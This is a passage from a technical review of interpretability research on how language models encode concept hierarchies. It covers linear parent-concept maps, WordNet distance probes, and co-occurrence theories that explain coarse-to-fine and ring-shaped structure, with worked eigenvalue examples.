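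That comparison gives the strongest result in the paper. Park, Choe and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of noun concepts and compared it with the pair's distance in WordNet. In both Gemma and LLaMA-3, concepts with the same parent, such as "bird" and "mammal", tend to have similar vectors. After shuffling, parents and children remained similar because they still had words in common, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. Neither nested lists nor high dimension can explain why siblings are similar in the original data.

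The objection therefore leaves evidence only that sibling concepts share a direction in the output vectors of both models. This direction could be a separate "animal" component, as the theorem suggests, but words used in similar ways would also have similar vectors. Nava and Wyart found that even in a model built only from word co-occurrence, the differences between child and parent are nearly perpendicular to the parent.

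A stricter test would estimate the parent concept without the child's words, as suggested earlier for the features of days. If all animals share a large component, mammal words should still score close to 1 on an "animal" vector estimated without them. If we estimate "bird or tool" from tools alone, bird words should score close to 0. The test would still apply only to the output vectors, because Park, Choe and colleagues derive their whitening from the unembedding matrix and leave open how to measure angles in earlier layers.

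## Reading the parent concept from a model's hidden states

Sakata and colleagues look for parent concepts in the middle layers of language models, which the theory of perpendicular output vectors does not cover. Their method also handles names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Given a model's activation at "Osaka", it identifies "Japan" as the parent far more often than chance. But it identifies each link in a hierarchy separately, and the results sometimes contradict each other.

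### From Cairo to Egypt

Sakata and colleagues adapt Linear Relational Concepts, a 2024 method for relations in general, by fitting a separate linear map for each level of a hierarchy in each subject area. In one hierarchy, Cairo is in Egypt, Egypt is in Northern Africa and Northern Africa is in Africa, so they fit one map from city to country, another from country to region and a third from region to continent.

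For the first step in Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure is:

1. Collect eight pairs, such as Paris and France, in prompts that ask for the parent. Record the child's activation s in layer 12, at the last token of its name, and the parent's activation o in layer 21, averaged over the tokens of its name.
2. For each pair, calculate the Jacobian, the matrix of how much every entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. The average Jacobian is W and the average remainder is b, so that o ≈ Ws + b.
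3. Run the map backwards for each country, using v = W†(o − b). Average the results over the prompts with that country as parent, and scale the average to length 1.
4. Take the dot product of Cairo's activation with every country's direction v, and choose the country with the largest one.

Ordinary regression could not estimate the matrix W from eight pairs, because W has almost 17 million entries. But the Jacobian of the model's computation between the two layers gives a value for every entry from a single pair.

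The matrix W† is a low-rank inverse, which reverses W only along the directions that W stretches most. Suppose W multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.01. A full inverse would divide by 0.01 along the second direction, so an error of 0.1 in the parent's activation would grow to 10. The low-rank inverse ignores the second direction.

Step 3 starts from the parent's own activation, so it can produce a direction for a country that was not used to fit W and b. It still needs at least one prompt in which that country is the parent.

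### Known facts and unseen branches

The data cover five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The location tree links each place to the larger place that contains it, while the other four link each item to its type. The location tree is by far the largest, with 5 continents, 22 regions, 263 countries and territories, and almost 28,000 places below them. The trees for people, organisations and organisms have one fewer level. In the people tree, for example, Lionel Messi falls under soccer player, which falls under athlete.

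Sakata and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each model, they kept only the links that it identified correctly in a multiple-choice question with five options. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly for 90% of the places at the lowest level but only 44% of the research topics. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, about 3% of its correct answers for places would be lucky guesses, compared with about a third of those for research topics. This may be one reason research topics score lowest in the main results.

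They assigned whole top-level branches of each tree to either training or testing. In the location domain, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so success on the test can't come from memorising which cities belong to Egypt.

### Accuracy and interventions

Accuracy is the share of test items for which the method chooses the correct parent. Sakata and colleagues compared their maps with two baselines. The first uses the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's direction. The second is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates groups by the widest possible margin. An SVM can't predict a parent missing from its training data, so they also trained it on some of the test data.

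They also tested whether the concept directions control the model's output. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activation at "Paris" in every layer and added the direction for Germany. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows both scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each tree.

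| Domain | Accuracy: maps | SVM | Averages | Intervention success: maps | SVM | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

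The linear maps do best in every domain on both measures. But the accuracies are hard to compare because they are averaged over levels, and some levels have fewer candidates. If the candidates for locations are only the parents in Asia and Africa, guessing would get half the continents, a tenth of the regions and about 1% of the countries right, for an average of roughly 0.2, which is still far below 0.68.

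The criterion for success is lenient because the new parent only has to become more likely than the old one, so "Germany" could still be less likely than "Spain". This intervention swaps one parent for another at the same level, whereas the weekday interventions on GPT-2 tested what siblings share. In Llama, it switched Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player but did not switch LeBron James from basketball player to tennis player.

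The gap between reading accuracy and intervention success was largest for Qwen3 14B. On organism examples that all four models answered correctly, the maps reached an accuracy of 0.80 but an intervention success of only 0.12. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not linearly encode the information it uses for its predictions.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be the format of the prompts. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions that list the possible parents. When the researchers applied the same method to plain sentences such as "Cairo is part of", success in Qwen3 14B rose from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms and from 0.28 to 0.78 for people.

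Plain sentences also reduce the advantage of the linear maps. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the intervention success of simple averages for people from 0.10 to 0.70, compared with 0.92 for the maps. In Qwen3 14B, averages did better than the maps for locations (0.79 against 0.71) and organisms (0.54 against 0.47). The average of the children can therefore sometimes steer the model from one parent to another as well as a direction derived from the model's own computation.

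### Dimensions, domains and shape

Sakata and colleagues varied the rank of W†, the number of directions along which it reverses the map. Scores were highest at ranks of about 150 to 250, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120 entries. They conclude that hierarchical information occupies a relatively small subspace. But the best rank also depends on how much noise the inverse amplifies. A map also needs enough dimensions to distinguish all the parents, whether or not they form levels. Testing a relation without levels, such as musicians and their instruments, would show whether this range is specific to hierarchies.

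To find out whether the domains use the same subspace, the researchers fitted a map on one domain and tested it on another. Accuracy often remained fairly high, but intervention success fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains almost no intervention worked. They also compared the maps directly. For two maps of rank r, the overlap is

(1/r)‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖²

where the columns of V_A and V_B are the perpendicular directions in the child's activation to which each map responds, and the double bars square and add up all the entries. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are identical. For random subspaces of rank 160 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.04. The measured overlap was lower between domains than within them, which fits the failed interventions.

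A direction can pass one test and fail the other if only a small part of it is relevant. Suppose a tenth of the "Egypt" direction separates Egyptian cities from others, and the rest lies along directions in which cities hardly differ. The dot products can still rank Egypt first for Cairo, but adding the direction mostly changes things that don't affect the answer. High accuracy across domains could also come from simple association, since related names may have similar activations. Comparing Cairo's activation with Egypt's without the map, as a baseline, would show how much the map contributes.

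Although the subspaces differ, Sakata and colleagues argue that the parent directions within them form similar shapes. In plots of the main directions of variation, the vectors for places in Africa group together, as do those for Asia, and within each group the vectors separate by level. The method itself could produce this separation. Each level has its own W and b, and the term −W†b shifts all the vectors at one level by the same amount before scaling, so countries could lie apart from regions even if the model did not represent level.

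The researchers also used persistent homology, which can compare the shapes of two sets of points that have no one-to-one correspondence. The method grows balls around all the points at the same rate and records the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a baseline.

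The baselines were random vectors, and nouns from film reviews, business reviews, programming questions and the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. The researchers took the nouns' activations straight from the child layer, but applied an inverse map, averaging and scaling to the hierarchical vectors. Vectors that go through the same steps may look alike because of those steps. Directions for musical instruments, made with the same steps, would be a fairer comparison.

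### Correct links and inconsistent chains

The accuracies concern single links. Sakata and colleagues also give examples of whole chains as Llama 3.1 8B's activations yield them.

| Entity | Predicted chain | Correct chain |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa | Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa |
| Leping | India, Eastern Asia, Asia | China, Eastern Asia, Asia |
| Dolphin | Cetacea, fish | Cetacea, mammal |
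| The New York Times Company | Consumer goods company, company | Media company, company |
| Information retrieval | Information systems, computer science, social sciences | Information systems, computer science, physical sciences |

The chain for the New York Times Company has the wrong parent, consumer goods company, but the chain is still consistent because a consumer goods company is a company. The chain for Leping is impossible because it puts India in Eastern Asia. Both chains have the same accuracy because each has one wrong link. The chain for the dolphin has the right parent, Cetacea (the group of whales and dolphins), but the wrong grandparent, fish.

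Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers had removed the links that Llama got wrong in the multiple-choice test. The maps have no mechanism for keeping a chain consistent. Sakata and colleagues define each map to take the immediate child as its input, so the answer "Eastern Asia" would come from the activation at "China", even though the previous map had placed Leping in India. One map also could not pass its result to the next, because in Llama 3.1 8B each map runs from layer 12 to layer 21, and the next one takes an activation from layer 12.

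The average accuracy does not determine the share of fully correct chains. If the researchers had measured all the links on the same set of chains, the share for locations, with three links and an average accuracy of 0.68, could be anywhere from 4%, if the errors fell on different chains, to 68%, if they fell on the same ones. It would be 31% if errors were independent and equally common at each level. For organisations, with two links and an average of 0.93, the range would be only 86% to 93%.

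Even a perfect score would show only that a researcher can assemble the tree from separate answers. To test whether one activation encodes the whole chain, researchers could read the country, region and continent from the activation for a single city, such as Cairo, and count how often the three are consistent. They could also extend an intervention that made Llama place Silvassa, an Indian city, in Japan. If country and region belong to one structure, the same intervention should also make the model place Silvassa in Eastern Asia instead of Southern Asia.

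*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports a test of whether a whole taxonomy can be recovered from a model's activations at once. The researchers continued training two small models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, on data that contained a taxonomy. They then clustered the layer 8 activations at the last token of each entity's name. The clustering recovered the taxonomy perfectly in OLMo and almost perfectly in Pythia, but it failed in the same models before this training.

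The earlier models are a strong null baseline because the names, the layer and the clustering method are the same. Entities that shared a deeper category also had more similar activations, as one would expect if the representation had levels. The result shows that a language model can arrange entities in a complete tree after learning about them from text, but not that models have such a tree for dolphins or cities, which they learn about from far less orderly data.

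### Distances in WordNet

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, also test many levels together, but in ordinary pretrained models. They look for a linear transformation B that makes distances between activations match distances in WordNet. For activations hᵢ and hⱼ of two nouns, it minimises the sum over all pairs of

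| ‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖² − dᵢⱼ |

where dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between the nouns. Other researchers had developed this kind of probe for the grammatical trees of sentences.

Squared distances between vectors can match path lengths in a tree. Suppose "day" is at the origin, and each link in the tree adds a unit vector perpendicular to all the others. Monday is two links from "day", through "weekday", and Saturday is two links from "day", through "weekend". The path from Monday to Saturday therefore has four links, and the squared distance between them is also 4. A model would pass the test exactly if each child's vector equaled its parent's plus a vector of a fixed length, perpendicular to all the other added vectors.

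The match is much weaker in real models. Orhan and colleagues used 35,352 noun entries and a probe with 200 dimensions. They compared the two sets of distances on pairs left out of training using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both sets rank the pairs in the same order and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. The best layer reached 0.41 in Llama 2 13B and 0.29 in Pythia 1.4B. The same models reached 0.82 and 0.81 on the grammatical trees of sentences.

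The limit of 200 dimensions probably explains little of the shortfall. An exact fit for so many nouns would need far more dimensions, but a random projection of a perfect tree to 200 dimensions would typically change each squared distance by only about 10%. Training the probe to match exact distances may matter more. Orhan and colleagues point out that a model has little reason to represent the distance from "dog" to "river" as precisely as the distance from "dog" to "cat". When they trained another probe only to rank related nouns above unrelated ones, it recovered the links better.

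A correlation of 0.41 also doesn't require many levels of hierarchy. If a model separated animals, tools and places but had no finer structure, pairs within a group would be closer than pairs across groups in both the activations and WordNet, so the correlation would still be positive. A two-dimensional probe placed the largest groups of mammals well but missed the exact links. Orhan and colleagues also looked for broad categories appearing before narrow ones during training, but did not find this order.

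Shared words could also raise the score, since pairs like "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and have a word in common. Speech models scored about 0.1, and models trained on music or environmental sounds scored in the same range, so Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' score to sound. Text models scored much higher, but they can also use the repeated word. A test restricted to nouns with no words in common would remove this advantage.

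In all the models, the correlation was highest in the middle layers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) also finds most of the signal for word relations in the middle layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. Its probes recognise hyponymy (the relation of a narrower word to a broader one) more easily than hypernymy (the reverse). The two are the same WordNet link read in opposite directions, so a probe's accuracy depends on the direction tested as well as on whether the model represents the link.

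Orhan and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the output, so their result shows only that the parent concept can be read from them. Nava and Wyart note that linear maps from child to parent also work in skip-gram embeddings, which are word vectors that a much simpler model than a transformer learns by predicting which words occur near each other.

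## How word co-occurrence produces coarse-to-fine structure

Nava and Wyart trace the hierarchy in a language model's output vectors to the tendency of words that are close in a taxonomy to appear near one another in text. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this tendency alone produces word vectors whose largest components separate broad categories and whose smaller components separate narrower ones. A similar argument explains why months form a ring, and comparing the two arguments suggests how to tell a ring, such as the weekdays, from a tree.

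### From word counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart count how often pairs of words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They then compare each count with chance:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j measure how common each word is. The score is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and never more than 2.

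Word2vec, the best-known skip-gram model, learns vectors whose dot products approximate these scores. Nava and Wyart therefore skip the training and calculate the vectors from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For each eigenvector, they calculate one coordinate of a word's vector by multiplying the word's number by the square root of the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues therefore contribute most to the word vectors, and a model with few dimensions keeps only those.

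### Two assumptions about text

The theory assumes that a pair's score is always positive, depends only on the number of links between the two words in the taxonomy, and falls as that number rises.

To check this, Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs of WordNet nouns at each distance from 0 to 6. The average score fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links. At one link, as between "bird" and "animal", the curve gives 0.57, which corresponds to occurring together 80% more often than chance. At two links it gives 0.166, or 18% more often, and at four links 0.014, or 1.4% more often.

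These are averages, and the theory does not account for how much individual pairs differ from them. Nava and Wyart found that the score still falls with distance among pairs whose lowest shared category is equally deep in the tree. This rules out the explanation that close pairs score highly only because the category they share is more specific.

The assumptions don't require the links to mean "is a kind of". If "tyre" occurs near "car" more often than near "vehicle", a tree of parts would produce the same structure.

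### Four words in two pairs

Take the words "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower". Bird and fish are both two links apart, through "animal", and so are tree and flower, through "plant". Any animal word is four links from any plant word. The fitted curve gives these scores:

| | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Fish | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
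| Tree | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| Flower | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

If we multiply this matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1), the entry for "bird" is 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11. The entry for "fish" is the same, and those for "tree" and "flower" are −2.11. The list has only been rescaled, so it is an eigenvector. The matrix has four in total:

| Eigenvector | What it separates | Eigenvalue | Value |
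|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | f(0) + f(2) + 2f(4) | 2.16 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Animals from plants | f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) | 2.11 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Bird from fish | f(0) − f(2) | 1.80 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Tree from flower | f(0) − f(2) | 1.80 |

The animal–plant eigenvalue exceeds the bird–fish one by 2(f(2) − f(4)), so the broad split comes first whenever siblings occur together more often than words from different branches. If the two scores were equal, all three contrasts would have the same eigenvalue and none would come first. In an embedding with only two dimensions, "bird" and "fish" would have identical vectors, because they have the same value on both remaining coordinates.

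### The symmetry argument and the two theorems

Larger trees follow the same pattern because swapping the two branches below any category leaves all the distances unchanged. For the contrast between bird and fish, the argument has three steps:

1. Give "bird" the value 1, "fish" the value −1 and every other word 0.
2. Multiply by M. Any word outside the "animal" branch is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so their contributions cancel and its result is 0. The same happens at "animal" itself.
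3. "Bird" and "fish" get results of equal size and opposite sign, so the contrast is an eigenvector.

If the branches contain several levels, multiplying by the matrix can mix contrasts at different depths below the same category, but not contrasts below different categories. The first theorem states that, for a binary tree whose branches all have the same depth, the matrix's eigenvectors can be chosen so that each either varies only with depth in the tree or contrasts the two branches below one category.

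The second theorem concerns their order by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector that has the same sign for every word. If category A has more levels beneath it than category B, the leading contrast below A has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast below B.

We can see why by adding the words "organism", "animal" and "plant" to the example. A contrast below "organism" can now combine two levels: animal against plant, and the two kinds of animal against the two kinds of plant. The matrix for these two levels is

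| | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | 1.80 | 0.74 |
| Lower level | 0.74 | 2.11 |

A contrast below "animal" has only one level, so its matrix is just the top-left entry, 1.80. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can't be smaller than that of its top-left corner. For the broad split, the largest eigenvalue is 2.71, so adding the category words widens the gap between the broad and narrow splits from 0.30 to 0.91.

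The theorem orders only the leading contrast below each category. In the seven-word example, "organism" has another contrast with an eigenvalue of 1.20, which ranks below the bird–fish contrast at 1.80. The tree–flower contrast also has an eigenvalue of 1.80, so any linear combination of it and the bird–fish contrast is an eigenvector too, including one that groups birds with trees and fish with flowers. A researcher who labelled components one by one could mistake these groups for categories.

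Nava and Wyart extend the first theorem to trees in which every category at the same level has the same number of branches. WordNet trees are irregular, so the result holds only approximately for them.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

For the tests, Nava and Wyart used WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B and removed ambiguous words, which left 11,735. They sampled binary trees of 15 words: a root, its two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. Only 21 root words had enough suitable descendants. For each root, they sampled up to 5,000 trees, but many of these must share words, so they are far from 5,000 independent tests.

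They compared the eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those calculated from the word2vec-style vectors and from Gemma's unembedding vectors. Individual eigenvectors are arbitrary when their eigenvalues are equal, so they compared the spaces spanned by the first k eigenvectors of each. They used the same overlap measure as Sakata and colleagues, which is 1 for identical spaces and averages k/15 if one of the spaces is random. Each tree's score is the sum of the overlap minus k/15 for k from 1 to 15, which has a maximum of 7 and averages 0 for random spaces.

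Both word2vec and Gemma scored above two shuffled baselines. One baseline reassigned vectors among all the words in the vocabulary. The other kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions, which is stricter because it preserves any similarity that all 15 words share. The result also held for a different curve and for unembedding vectors without whitening. With smaller trees of seven words, most of the 144 available roots still scored above the stricter baseline.

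These baselines rule out a random arrangement, but not a simpler structure. A representation that separated the two main branches and arranged everything else at random would score roughly 3 out of 7. Comparing the real scores with that two-group model's scores would show how much evidence there is for the finer splits.

The match was much weaker for activations inside the models. Nava and Wyart entered single words, such as "Animal", into Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the middle-layer activations scored above the baselines but well below the unembedding vectors. This limits how much the theory explains about trees built from hidden activations, including those of Shafran and colleagues. But a single word without context is an unusual input, and other layers might match better.

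### Right angles without a language model

Nava and Wyart also repeated the test of Park, Choe and colleagues, which checks whether the difference between a child's and a parent's vector is perpendicular to the parent's. They applied it to artificial vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were close to 0, as in Gemma, although they varied more. When a random concept replaced each parent, the cosines moved well away from 0.

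This confirms that the result doesn't require a language model, but the test can't identify co-occurrence as the cause. Suppose the vector for a category is the plain average of its own word and its members, so that "animal" is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". We can compare the fitted curve with a vocabulary in which all words are perpendicular and equally long:

| Vectors | Bird with parent "animal" | Bird with parent "plant" |
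|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| All words perpendicular | 0 | −0.50 |

The perpendicular word vectors do slightly better on the right-angle test than the co-occurrence model, because nested word lists produce right angles by themselves. Drawing 70% of the words separately for each concept, as Nava and Wyart did, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The order of the eigenvectors is better evidence for Nava and Wyart's theory, because perpendicular word vectors of equal length would not produce any order.

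### An earlier account based on learning

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived coarse-to-fine structure from data on items and their properties instead of running text. They studied a linear network with one hidden layer that learns to predict an item's properties, such as whether a canary can fly.

The network learns each distinction in an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the distinction in the data. Suppose a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose can all grow, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The distinction between animals and plants then has a strength of √3, while the distinction between the canary and the salmon has a strength of 1. More properties depend on the broad distinction, so the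 network learns it in about 60% of the time it takes to learn the narrow one.

Saxe and colleagues' proof concerns the order in which a network learns coarse and fine distinctions, whereas Nava and Wyart predict the relative sizes of these distinctions in the finished vectors. A language model could show one pattern without the other, and Orhan and colleagues found no coarse-to-fine order during training. The proof also assumes a linear network that starts with very small weights, so it may not apply to transformers.

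### The same argument for months

Co-occurrence statistics with a different symmetry produce representations arranged in a ring. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. January and March occur together about as often as June and August. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the co-occurrence matrix nearly unchanged, just as swapping two branches does for a tree.

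The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the year. Each wave has a cosine and a sine version, shifted from each other by a quarter of a cycle. Both versions have the same eigenvalue because shifting the months doesn't change the matrix. The two largest components that vary across months usually complete one cycle per year, and using them as coordinates puts the months on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. When they set the scores between all pairs of months to the value expected by chance, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May" because of its other meaning). The circle survived because seasonal words also carry information about where each month belongs in the year. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten such words were enough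 to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

A taxonomy may survive in the same way if many other words distinguish its branches. The vectors for "bird" and "animal" might therefore stay related even if every sentence that mentions both were removed from the training text, so training a model on the edited text would not cleanly test whether the hierarchy comes from word counts. Nava and Wyart do not report this experiment.

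Both also co-authored the study on months, so the two theories are not independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, a different group, provide support in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear in internet texts, ignoring word order. Correlations between the words produced clusters of related meanings and cyclical arrangements, especially when training penalised large weights.

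### Ring or tree for the days of the week

A ring, such as the days of the week, also has a coarse-to-fine order, because slow waves usually have larger eigenvalues than fast ones. The slowest wave can give one half of the week positive values and the other half negative ones, which looks like a split between two categories. To distinguish a ring from a tree, we need to compare several eigenvalues.

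The first step, subtracting the average of the seven day vectors, removes whatever all days share and leaves at most six eigenvalues above zero. Suppose the scores for the ring are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for days one, two and three steps apart, and the scores for the tree are 0.166 for two weekdays or the two weekend days and 0.014 for a weekday and a weekend day, as in the fitted curve. A day's score with itself is 1.967 in both.

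| Eigenvalue | Ring | Weekday and weekend tree |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| Second | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Third | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| Fourth | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| Fifth | 1.59 | 1.80 |
| Sixth | 1.59 | 1.80 |

The ring has three pairs of equal eigenvalues. The tree has one large eigenvalue for the contrast between weekdays and weekend, followed by five equal ones, four for differences among Monday to Friday and one for Saturday against Sunday. The second eigenvalue therefore best distinguishes the two, because it equals the first in a ring but the third in a tree. The eigenvectors are also worth checking, because the tree's leading eigenvector gives all five weekdays the same value, which a single slow wave around the ring cannot do.

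Real vectors may combine a ring with a contrast between groups. Adding a weekday–weekend contrast to an even ring of days makes the ring's two leading eigenvalues unequal. The eigenvalue for the direction from the weekend towards Wednesday grows, while the eigenvalue for the perpendicular direction, which separates the start of the working week from its end, stays the same. About 65% of the contrast's squared length lies in the plane of these two directions, so a plot of only that plane would show a stretched ring and omit the rest of the contrast.

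*Spokes, not a Ring* reports uneven gaps between neighbouring days, so the eigenvalues are unlikely to form exactly equal pairs in practice. Researchers would need to recalculate them on many samples of sentences to see whether the differences within pairs exceed the sampling error. The test uses only the arrangement of the seven day vectors, so it works whether or not the space between them has a meaning.

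Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states, and Nava and Wyart tested binary trees of nouns, but neither study tested the days of the week. Such a test would be most informative if it examined both the word counts in the text and the model's activations, because phrases such as "Monday to Friday" could already create a weekday group in the counts. If the counts contained only a ring but the activations also contained a weekday–weekend contrast, simple co-occurrence could not explain that contrast.

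### What an origin in text settles

Word2vec has no component that handles categories or passes properties from parent to child. If its vectors have the same coarse-to-fine order as Gemma's, that order is not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchy. The support for this conclusion is fairly good for output vectors and weaker for middle layers.

Nava and Wyart go further, writing that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results don't establish the second half. A language model learns by improving its predictions, and a shared "animal" component can improve them by making all animal words more likely in a text about animals. Training could therefore strengthen a component both because the words occur together and because representing what they share is useful, since these two explanations describe the same process.

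Context also changes how word counts affect a model's representations. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B bare month names, "May" remained out of place on the circle at every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded in later layers as the model used the context to resolve the word's ambiguity. A fixed vector based on counts of all uses of "May" cannot adjust to context.

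A model may not use the structure that co-occurrence produces. Text statistics can explain where the calendar circles come from, and the circles do affect models' answers to date questions, but models use them only partially. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B does the addition with components that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suit decimal numbers, rather than every 12 months. Similarly, a model could use a parent direction to choose among animal words but rely on something else to infer that a canary has feathers because it is a bird. An experimenter could test this by removing the "bird" direction from the activation at "canary" and comparing the effect on both tasks.
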